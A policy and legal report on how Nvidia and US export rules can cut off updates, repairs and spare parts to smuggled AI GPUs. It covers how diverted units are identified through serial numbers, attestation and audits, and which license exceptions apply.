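# Refusing firmware updates, spare parts and repairs to disable non-compliant AI chips

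## What a cut-off is and how it differs from a kill switch

A support cut-off is a refusal to supply updates, spare parts, repairs or replacements for a particular piece of hardware or to a particular owner. A manufacturer can choose to impose one, or a government can order it to. This report covers cut-offs for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic when companies train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, says it already refuses to support GPUs obtained in breach of US export rules.

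For AI chips, those rules date from October 2022. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began using the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China. Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a place, owner or use that these rules forbid. Most known chip smuggling is diversion in which a company in Southeast Asia buys servers, declares itself the final user and ships them on to China.

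A cut-off aimed at diversion has to work unit by unit, from a list of serial numbers. A GPU or server on such a list is a listed unit. Refusing to support every Nvidia chip in China would be simpler, but many of them arrived legally. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts Chinese imports of the H20 alone at almost $18 billion. Nvidia designed that chip to comply with earlier rules. The Trump administration has since cleared sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

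A GPU that worked when it left the factory will keep working for some time, even if Nvidia refuses to support it. What a server needs from outside after delivery determines whether refusing support can make listed units useless, how soon, and with what downsides.

### The parts of a GPU server

Buyers usually purchase GPUs in servers that hold eight. Each GPU comes as a module, a small circuit board that carries the processor and, in the same package, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM feeds data to the processor far faster than ordinary memory could. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022 and still the common yardstick for AI chips, has 80 gigabytes of it. Because the memory and processor share one package, a technician cannot replace a bad stack the way they could replace the memory in a desktop computer.

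The eight modules sit on a connecting board with switch chips that let every GPU exchange data directly with every other. A second, more ordinary board holds the central processors, main memory and drives. Network cards, usually one per GPU, link the server to hundreds or thousands of other servers, since training a large model takes far more than eight GPUs. The rest is power supplies and cooling. An eight-H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat that fans or a liquid loop must remove.

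Many firms sell fans, power supplies, drives and main memory, so an owner whom Nvidia refuses to serve can still fix or replace those fairly easily. But only Nvidia supplies the GPU modules and the board that connects them, which companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte build servers around. If those fail, the owner must turn to second-hand parts, more smuggling or an independent repair shop.

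The server also depends on several layers of software. Firmware is software stored on a device that starts the device and runs its basic functions. The GPU modules, switch chips, network cards and management controller each have their own. The management controller is a small separate computer through which an operator can watch temperatures or restart the server. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs run only signed firmware, meaning firmware that carries a valid cryptographic signature from Nvidia, so an outsider cannot simply write a replacement. Programs use the GPU through the driver, which is software on the host computer. Above the driver are programming libraries, chiefly Nvidia's CUDA collection, with ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing data between GPUs. PyTorch, the framework in which most AI researchers write their models, relies on these libraries when it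 runs on Nvidia hardware.

Once all of this is in place, the server can start up without a message from Nvidia and run without an internet connection. Updates fix bugs and security holes and make the server compatible with newer programs. Without them, it still does what it did before.

### Refusing support, expiring licences and remote disabling

People often talk about "switching off" smuggled chips without distinguishing between measures that work quite differently. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a working GPU if the manufacturer does nothing.

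Under a cut-off, the GPU keeps working. The owner is harmed only later, when a module fails and no replacement arrives, or when a new program needs a driver that the owner cannot get.

Under offline licensing, a GPU stops working after a set amount of use unless it receives a new licence signed by the manufacturer. Withholding the next licence stops the chip, so nobody has to reach it over a network.

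A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable working hardware remotely. The GPU keeps running unless someone sends the command. The command has to reach the machine, so an owner who keeps the server off the internet may escape it.

The main practical advantage of a cut-off is that it needs nothing special inside the chip, so Nvidia can apply it to GPUs it sold years ago. Offline licensing has to be part of the design before the chip leaves the factory. A kill switch could in principle be added later through an update, which makes the two measures harder to tell apart. An update with code that slows or stops a listed unit would be a kill switch, even if it came through the ordinary support channel, whereas withholding an update is a cut-off.

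Of these measures, only the cut-off is in use against diverted Nvidia data-centre GPUs as of December 2026. Offline licensing remains a proposal. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denies that the company's GPUs contain kill switches and argues that such switches would help hackers. Chinese officials have alleged that backdoors already exist. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 that would require tracking technology in the chips and leave open the possibility of remote disabling. Much of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the chips contain backdoors or kill switches.

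### Nvidia's stated policy

Nvidia has announced its refusal of support several times, usually in reply to news of another smuggling case.

- On 24 July 2025, after the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of its chips had entered China illegally, a spokesperson said that data centres need service and support, "which we provide only to authorized NVIDIA products". Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition* (2025) carries the statement.
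- In August 2025 US prosecutors accused two people of sending H100s to China through a California company, ALX Solutions. Nvidia's response, as The Decoder reported it, was that diverted products get no support, updates or services.
- In May 2026 the company told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that it gives diverted systems no service or support, and called diversion "a recipe for failure".
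- On 24 June 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told shareholders that smugglers would get neither support nor repairs, and described data centres built from smuggled products as a dead end.
- In late July 2026, after Taiwanese authorities had detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, a spokesperson said that diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates". The wording appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

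The statements cover both software and physical repair. They don't specify how Nvidia recognises a diverted unit when someone requests support, or whether the refusal of updates extends to drivers that anyone can download. Some of Nvidia's ordinary terms already exclude people who buy diverted units. For example, the warranty on its DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, covers only original purchases from Nvidia's own shop or an authorized reseller, and excludes people who acquire one used. Data-centre GPUs come under other contracts, so this is only an illustration.

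The statements also mix a policy with a prediction. There is no particular reason to doubt that Nvidia refuses support, since that is its own conduct. The prediction that diverted systems will therefore fail is a claim about engineering and economics, and Nvidia has an interest in having people believe it. The Next Web pointed out that the "dead end" line both reassures Washington and warns off buyers. It also makes new controls inside the chip look less necessary.

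### How much hardware is at stake

Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

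In the most careful public estimate, Epoch AI calculates that smugglers had moved the computing capacity of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, enough to fill some 58,000 eight-GPU servers.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with cases from indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but the range is still wide because the share of smuggling that is detected is close to a guess.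 Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% that relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The largest case in that tally involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, repackage them in unmarked boxes and send many of them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the inspectors and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun,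 pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

Other buyers have only a handful of chips each. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and government records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. A cut-off would require finding these owners too.

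Reports from autumn 2026 give more direct evidence on whether diverted hardware works. In October, Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had found 32 B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, through monitoring systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom (originally reported in Liu, *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*). *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) adds that Lava used data from Nvidia's own monitoring tool, which someone had left open without a password. If so, the chips were installed and running, because the tool collects its readings from GPUs in a running machine with a working driver. However, Lava could not establish where the chips were, so the find is weaker evidence of an illegal export than of Chinese use.

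Thirty-two chips would fill four servers. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is arguably true relative to the global stock of AI chips, of which smuggled chips make up about 3% by Epoch AI's central estimate, but it is not true relative to China's stock.

Larger equipment has also reached China, although Huang once claimed that Nvidia's newest systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of one in loan filings for a Shanghai data centre, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The owner had pledged the hardware as collateral for a loan of 96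 million yuan, about $14 million. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) notes that it is unclear how the rack got to China.

A bank that takes such a rack as security presumably expects it to keep some value. Buyers seem to expect the same. In June 2026 The Next Web put the grey-market price of a B300 server in China at roughly $1 million, nearly double the US list price, almost a year after Nvidia first announced that it would not support such machines. Scarcity explains the premium, but it would be strange to pay that much for a server expected to stop working soon, unless it could earn back its price first.

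## Identifying which units to cut off

Nvidia can refuse support to a diverted GPU only after someone identifies it as diverted. Journalists found the rack in Shanghai by reading a loan filing, but that method won't find several hundred thousand chips. A workable list has to connect serial numbers to owners and locations. Even that isn't always enough, because since November 2026 a GPU can breach the export rules without moving or changing hands.

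### What makes a unit non-compliant

Some GPUs go to China under false papers from the start, and others are diverted after a lawful sale. In both cases, finding out where the GPU is would be enough to identify it as one to cut off.

Location is less useful for chips that BIS has licensed for China. Under the licence conditions BIS set in January 2026, the recipient must screen its customers so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must also supply a list of remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or seven other places. An owner who stops screening after the chips arrive breaches the licence, even though the chips are where BIS agreed they could be. An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States, which would be a convenient time to record serial numbers.

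The remaining way to break the rules is to sell computing time to the wrong customer, and this one is new.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually lawfully rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Ordinary commercial training was allowed, but work that would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence was not.

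The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller can't avoid it by choosing not to look.

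Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, which is small for a commercial data centre. Sites that share work over a network as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer's work over several linked buildings.

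The rule also covers changes of use after the original export. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its GPUs for local customers needs a licence if it later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided such a service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Listing their GPUs for cut-off before then solely because they provided this service would be premature, although Morrison Foerster point out that BIS also makes contestable assertions about whether some earlier deployments were lawful.

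Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users, are exempt. So if a Chinese company rents two identical servers in the same room, the rule can apply to one and not the other because they run different programs.

A list of serial numbers is poorly suited to violations involving cloud services. Cloud operators usually assign a job to whichever suitable GPUs are free, so there may be no fixed set of 760 GPUs that served the Chinese customer. BIS could list every GPU in the building, but that would also hurt the other tenants. It could instead list a number of GPUs in proportion to the service, but that would be arbitrary. The evidence is in contracts, usage logs and company ownership records rather than in the hardware, and the offending service can start and stop without drawing attention.

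A separate part of the rule may make diversion easier to trace. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Either way, the government gets a record of the chips' intended recipients in the region through which most known smuggling passes. The rule is interim and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

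### Telling one GPU from another

The simplest identifier is the serial number printed on a label. Modules, servers and racks each have their own. Anyone can read the label without switching the machine on, and the number also appears in invoices, customs papers and, as in Shanghai, loan filings. But labels can be moved. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer them to dummy servers. A server with a genuine label may also no longer contain its original GPU modules.

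GPUs also store identifying numbers that the driver can read. An operator can list thousands of GPUs this way in minutes without opening a cabinet, which is how most companies keep their own inventories. But the numbers pass through the host computer, which the owner controls, so an owner can change the software to report the number of a different, compliant GPU.

A secret key built into the chip is much harder to fake. Nvidia put one into the H100 and its successors, mainly so that cloud customers could check a GPU before trusting it with confidential data. The chip uses the key for attestation, a signed statement of which unit it is and what firmware it runs. The exchange goes as follows:

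1. The checker sends the GPU a fresh random number.
2. The GPU measures the firmware it is running, adds the random number and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The checker uses a certificate from Nvidia to confirm that the signature came from a genuine GPU, and from which one.

Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer. To impersonate another GPU, they would have to extract its key from the silicon, which requires a well-equipped laboratory and must be repeated for every chip.

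Attestation doesn't establish where a chip is. A GPU in Shanghai can sign a valid statement, and its owner can route the reply through Malaysia so that it seems to come from there. A checker can test the GPU's location by timing the reply, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the checker's computer is in Singapore, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could answer in as little as 3 milliseconds. Shanghai is some 3,800 kilometres away, so the round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can't shorten that time, so a fast reply proves that the GPU is nearby. A slow reply is inconclusive, because the owner may have added delay or the network may be congested.

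Attestation also requires the owner to let the GPU respond. This is a serious gap for a tracking scheme but matters less for a cut-off, because an owner who wants an update or a spare part has to approach Nvidia or one of its partners, who can demand a valid attestation before they help. However, a dead GPU can't sign an attestation, and dead GPUs are the ones people want replaced. Nvidia would then have to rely on the printed number, or ask for attestations from the seven surviving modules in the same server and check that all eight were sold together.

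### Following the sales records

A module's serial number is useful only if someone knows who is supposed to have the module. Nvidia typically sells modules to a server maker, which builds them into servers and sells those to a distributor or directly to a data centre. Each company knows its own supplier and customer. To trace a module to its owner, an investigator has to combine these companies' records, including the server maker's record of which modules went into which machine.

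The Shanghai rack could be traced only part of the way. Bloomberg traced it back to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Gigabyte then said that it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). The gap is between Malaysia and Shanghai, where presumably the only people with records had a reason not to share them.

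The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers record the customer's name, business and headquarters, the final user, and the addresses where the items will be delivered and installed. It also advises them to get written confirmation that the data centre has enough power and cooling for the servers, and preferably to visit. Warning signs include a buyer that had bought no such chips before October 2022, or one with a home address and an order too large for personal use. This is sensible advice for judging customers, but the recommended list of items includes their export classification and not their serial numbers, so a seller could follow all of it and still not know which GPUs went where.

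Refusing to deal with a suspect customer also does little if other companies keep selling to it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, is under US criminal investigation over possible export violations, and US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the reason was Megaspeed's resistance to inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Yet Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Bloomberg findings reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Some of those chips may have been on order already, and some probably came through other sellers. A list of serial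 numbers would likewise do little if Nvidia's partners didn't apply it.

Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, and says that it cooperated with US inspections (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Such a census could be the most practical way to build a list. The auditor gets the serial numbers of the GPUs that suppliers say they sold to a company, and asks the company to produce each GPU. Any that the company can't produce, and can't show it lawfully resold or scrapped, become candidates for listing. Nobody has to find out where the missing GPUs went, because their serial numbers will already be on the list if someone later requests a repair.

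The method fails if the company was a front from the start and has disappeared. Every unit it bought is then suspect, but some may have been resold to people who didn't know the company was a front.

### Fleet Intelligence and site inspections

Nvidia has its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it describes as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (specialist cloud firms that mostly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. The tool had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

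The operator installs the software, which is free and open source, on its own servers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that in May Nvidia advertised it for showing where a company's GPUs are around the world, monitoring their health and cryptographically checking their integrity. The integrity check is presumably attestation of the kind described above. It is less clear how the tool establishes location. A dishonest operator could falsify the location if the tool relies on internet addresses or what the operator enters, but this would be far harder if it times signed replies.

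A hundred thousand GPUs is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone, and Epoch's figures imply a world stock of over 20 million H100-equivalents. The new requirement will raise the number, but it applies only to neoclouds, not to universities, telecoms companies or other buyers. Smugglers won't install the tool either. But it can show which GPUs aren't reporting. If a neocloud buys 8,000 GPUs and only 6,000 ever report, Nvidia knows which 2,000 to ask about. Some of those will be in a warehouse, awaiting repair or disconnected from the network, so a failure to report is a reason to investigate but not enough to justify a listing.

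Someone then has to inspect the site in person. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. In July 2026 it reportedly shortened its list of authorised customers in Asia, after sending inspectors and telephoning buyers to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that replicas can fool an inspector who only reads labels. An inspector who chose machines at random, had them switched on and sent each GPU a fresh attestation request would have detected the dummies at once, because a replica has no key.

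In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool to "detect and prevent chip smuggling" but now concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

### The Chip Security Act

The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement rather than company policy. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 12 November, lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, declarations by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The last option is the strictest and would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

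The choice between these options matters more than whether the bill passes, because they differ so much in strength. A company declaration is roughly what BIS already recommends, and a front company would readily sign one. A signed and timed signal from the chip would be a real improvement, but only for chips whose owners connect them to a network.

The bill is not law. As of mid-November, it was one of three chip security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

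Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of the industry's view. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in the bill looking feasible, so his word alone is weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for some of its customers, which suggests that checking location isn't infeasible in general. The association's objection is stronger for GPUs that stay offline, or for a mechanism that must withstand attacks by the GPU's owner. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

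### How often the list would be wrong

Any of these checks will make mistakes, and even a good one can make many. Suppose 5% of 1,000,000 GPUs are diverted, and a check flags 90% of the diverted units and 1% of the others. It catches 45,000 of the diverted GPUs and misses 5,000. It also flags 9,500 of the 950,000 compliant GPUs, so about 17% of the 54,500 flagged GPUs are compliant.

The figures are invented, so it's worth seeing how the result moves when they change:

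| Share diverted | Diverted units flagged | Compliant units flagged | Total flagged | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 54,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 18,900 | 52% |
| 5% | 25% | 1% | 22,000 | 43% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 45,950 | 2% |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if BIS ran the check on mostly honest customers. More than half the flags would be wrong. The third row uses Epoch AI's median guess for the share of smuggling that is discovered. The last row suggests putting effort into reducing false alarms, since cutting their rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nearly all the wrong flags without letting any more diverted GPUs through.

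The obvious way to reduce wrong flags is to check the flagged units a second time. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and failed independently, it would cut wrong flags from 9,500 to 95, but it would also clear another 4,500 diverted GPUs. Independence is hard to achieve because checks that draw on the same record repeat its mistakes, such as a clerk entering the wrong buyer for a shipment. A flag from sales records therefore needs confirmation from the hardware, such as a timed attestation or a visit, and a flag from an unresponsive GPU needs confirmation from the paperwork. One wrong entry for a GB300 rack flags 72 GPUs, so reviewers would do better to work through shipments and owners than through single chips.

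The review should come before the listing. Cutting off support doesn't stop a GPU from running, so waiting a month for the owner's answer does little harm, but for an honest owner with a failed module, a month without a replacement can be expensive. There might be an argument for acting first with a kill switch, because a diverted GPU does useful work every day that it runs. It would be reasonable to keep supporting a flagged unit while the owner has, say, 30 days to send an attestation, produce invoices or admit an inspector. If the owner ignores the request, that can count against them. BIS already tells sellers to treat a customer's unwillingness to provide assurances as a possible warning sign.

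Owners also need to know why their units are on the list so they can contest the decision. Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and preferably doesn't work for Nvidia, because the company would otherwise be judging its own customers and sometimes its own sales staff's mistakes. When an appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach every server maker and repair partner with a copy of the list. Entries made under the remote access rule should be reviewed even if nobody appeals, because the customer who caused the problem may have left.

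Appeals of this kind correct factual errors, so they do not help someone who bought a second-hand server in good faith and then learns that it was correctly listed as diverted. If the server is in a country where the buyer could lawfully own it, BIS could authorise support once the buyer identifies the seller, which would also give investigators a lead. If it is in China, restoring support would reward the diversion whatever the buyer knew, and the buyer's claim is against the seller.

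Warning buyers before they pay would be better. Mobile networks keep registers of stolen phones that buyers can search by serial number, and Nvidia could offer something similar for GPUs. But smugglers could use a fully public register to learn which of their units investigators had noticed, and sell those first. Nvidia could reduce this problem by answering only for a GPU that produces a fresh attestation, so a buyer would have to ask the seller to switch the machine on and run the check. Smugglers could still test their own stock one unit at a time, but Nvidia would learn from each test that the GPU was running and get some idea of where.

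## Checking what the law forbids, allows and requires

Before refusing to support a listed unit, Nvidia needs to know whether US law already forbids that support and whether another law or a contract entitles the owner to it. For GPUs in China, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly determine the answers. They forbid certain exports without a licence, with exceptions that include a few for repairs and updates, but they never oblige a company to repair anything.

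A replacement GPU module is itself an advanced AI chip, so sending one to China normally requires a licence from BIS, even if it replaces a broken one. License exceptions in the EAR allow controlled exports without an individual licence if the exporter meets their conditions. The exception for parts is called RPL, and the one for software is TSU.

### Replacement parts

License Exception RPL is section 740.10 of Title 15 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, the government's online text, a supplier can send a part to repair equipment that is already abroad if:

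- the part replaces a defective or worn one, one for one, and the owner needs it for an immediate repair;
- the equipment was lawfully exported, and nobody has violated the conditions of the original authorisation;
- the supplier is the original exporter, or has confirmed that the original export had proper authority;
- the part doesn't improve the equipment's capability or performance;
- the owner destroys the old part or promptly returns it.

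The condition about confirming authority puts the burden of proof on the supplier. Gigabyte's account traces the rack that turned up in Shanghai only as far as Malaysia, so Gigabyte couldn't use RPL to supply a new module for it, even if nobody ever proved who smuggled it. The ban on improvements means Nvidia can't replace a dead A100 with an H100, which could become a problem as stocks of older modules run down.

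RPL also forbids sending parts "to be held abroad as spares for future use". This handicaps large data centres, where modules fail regularly and operators like to keep replacements in stock. However, if the original authorisation let the buyer import some spares, the supplier can replace them as the owner uses them. A buyer who had ten spare modules approved with the first shipment can keep ten in stock, while a buyer who had none approved has to wait for a delivery after each failure.

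It is unclear how much of a server counts as a part under RPL. RPL includes "subassemblies", such as a printed circuit board with components mounted on it, which describes a GPU module well. It excludes major subsystems made up of several subassemblies, which could describe the board that carries all eight modules and their switch chips.

A separate paragraph of RPL covers replacing an entire defective product, but its terms are narrower. The original must have been shipped under "a license or authorization granted by BIS". The supplier must replace it free of charge, apart from transport and labour, and can't replace equipment that has worn out from normal use. A GPU that fails after four years of continuous training might count as worn out. The paragraph on parts, by contrast, expressly allows worn parts to be replaced.

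The owner can also send a faulty product abroad for repair and get it back, provided that the repair doesn't improve it. A supplier that keeps replacement modules in a Shanghai warehouse is still bound by all these conditions, because delivering a module to a customer is a transfer within China, which also requires a licence. But BIS's *License Exceptions* extends any exception for re-exports to such transfers, on the same terms. It also treats anyone who uses an exception as certifying that they have met its conditions, so a supplier that gets a server's history wrong is responsible for the mistake.

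### Software updates

License Exception TSU, section 740.13, covers updates that correct errors. Under eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, the original software must have been exported lawfully, the update can go only to the same consignee, and it must not "enhance the functional capacities of the original software". A patch for a security hole qualifies, but a driver that adds a new number format or makes the GPU faster doesn't, even if it also fixes bugs. To rely on this provision, Nvidia would have to issue a version that contains only the fixes.

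The same-consignee condition also excludes later owners, including those who bought their GPUs legally. Another part of TSU is less restrictive for them. It covers the minimum software and know-how needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment, wherever that equipment has lawfully gone. That should include the basic firmware on a replacement module and the instructions for fitting it.

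BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as exporting it, the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Whether a download needs an exception depends on how BIS classifies the software. Software published for anyone to use and redistribute can fall outside the EAR, though encryption software has its own rules. Nvidia's licence terms restrict redistribution, so it's debatable whether a free driver on its website counts as published.

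A BIS rule from December 2024 deals more directly with licence keys. It puts a key that unlocks hardware, or renews the right to use it, under the same controls as the hardware. If a chip needs a licence key to keep running, renewing the key would therefore require the same authorisation as exporting the chip.

### Limits for AI chips

Most license exceptions aren't available for advanced AI chips going to China. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, section 740.2, lists the few that are. They include RPL (servicing and replacement parts) and the parts of TSU (unrestricted technology and software) that cover bug fixes and the minimum software needed for operation, but not TSU's provision for mass-market software. The same limits apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore has to meet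 the same terms as one in Shanghai.

Companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get freely, can't use even these exceptions. The list includes well-known Chinese AI companies such as iFlytek and Megvii. Anyone running a "supercomputer" in China is also excluded. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the AI chip controls, allows no exception for parts destined for such a system. It defines a supercomputer as a computing system with at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

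Large AI clusters can reach that threshold. An A100 performs 19.5 trillion calculations per second in its fastest 64-bit mode, so about 5,100 of them make a supercomputer if they work as a single system and fit in the space. An H100 or H200 performs about 67 trillion, so the number needed is roughly 1,500, or fewer than 190 servers. The owners with the most GPUs to repair may therefore be unable to use RPL.

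Section 740.2(b) lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any license exception, in whole or in part, without notice, to protect national security or foreign policy interests. BIS can also stop a shipment at any stage and order its return. The government could therefore cut off repairs more broadly by withdrawing RPL for AI chips in China, without waiting for Congress. However, this would take repairs away from lawful buyers, because smugglers already can't use RPL.

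These provisions may have changed slightly since the summer. The text described above was current on 13 August 2026 for RPL, 9 July for section 740.2 and 8 June for TSU. The remote access rule of 19 November amended the part of the EAR that contains all three. Its official summary lists no change to repairs or bug fixes. Morrison Foerster report that the rule removed several exceptions created by the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Exporters would still be wise to check the current wording before shipping.

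The November rule affects repairs in Southeast Asia because its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia also covers replacement modules, unless an exception applies or the customer is exempt. A supplier that relies on the RPL exception there has to confirm how the original GPU arrived, which gives Nvidia's partners in the region a legal reason to trace serial numbers.

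### General Prohibition Ten

Even when RPL or TSU would let a company send support without a licence, General Prohibition Ten, section 736.2(b)(10), can require it to refuse. According to BIS's *General Prohibitions*, nobody may sell, finance, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service, in whole or in part" an item covered by the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No license exception overrides this. The text was current on 28 November 2026, and the remote access rule didn't amend the part that contains it.

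The prohibition depends on the GPU being serviced, not on what the supplier provides. A cooling fan needs no licence for China, but fitting one to a server known to contain smuggled H100s counts as servicing that server. The same applies to a bug fix, an engineer's advice or a free download that Nvidia knowingly provides for a listed unit. A loan can also be covered, so the lender that accepted the Shanghai rack as collateral would have a problem under US law if it knew the rack had arrived unlawfully.

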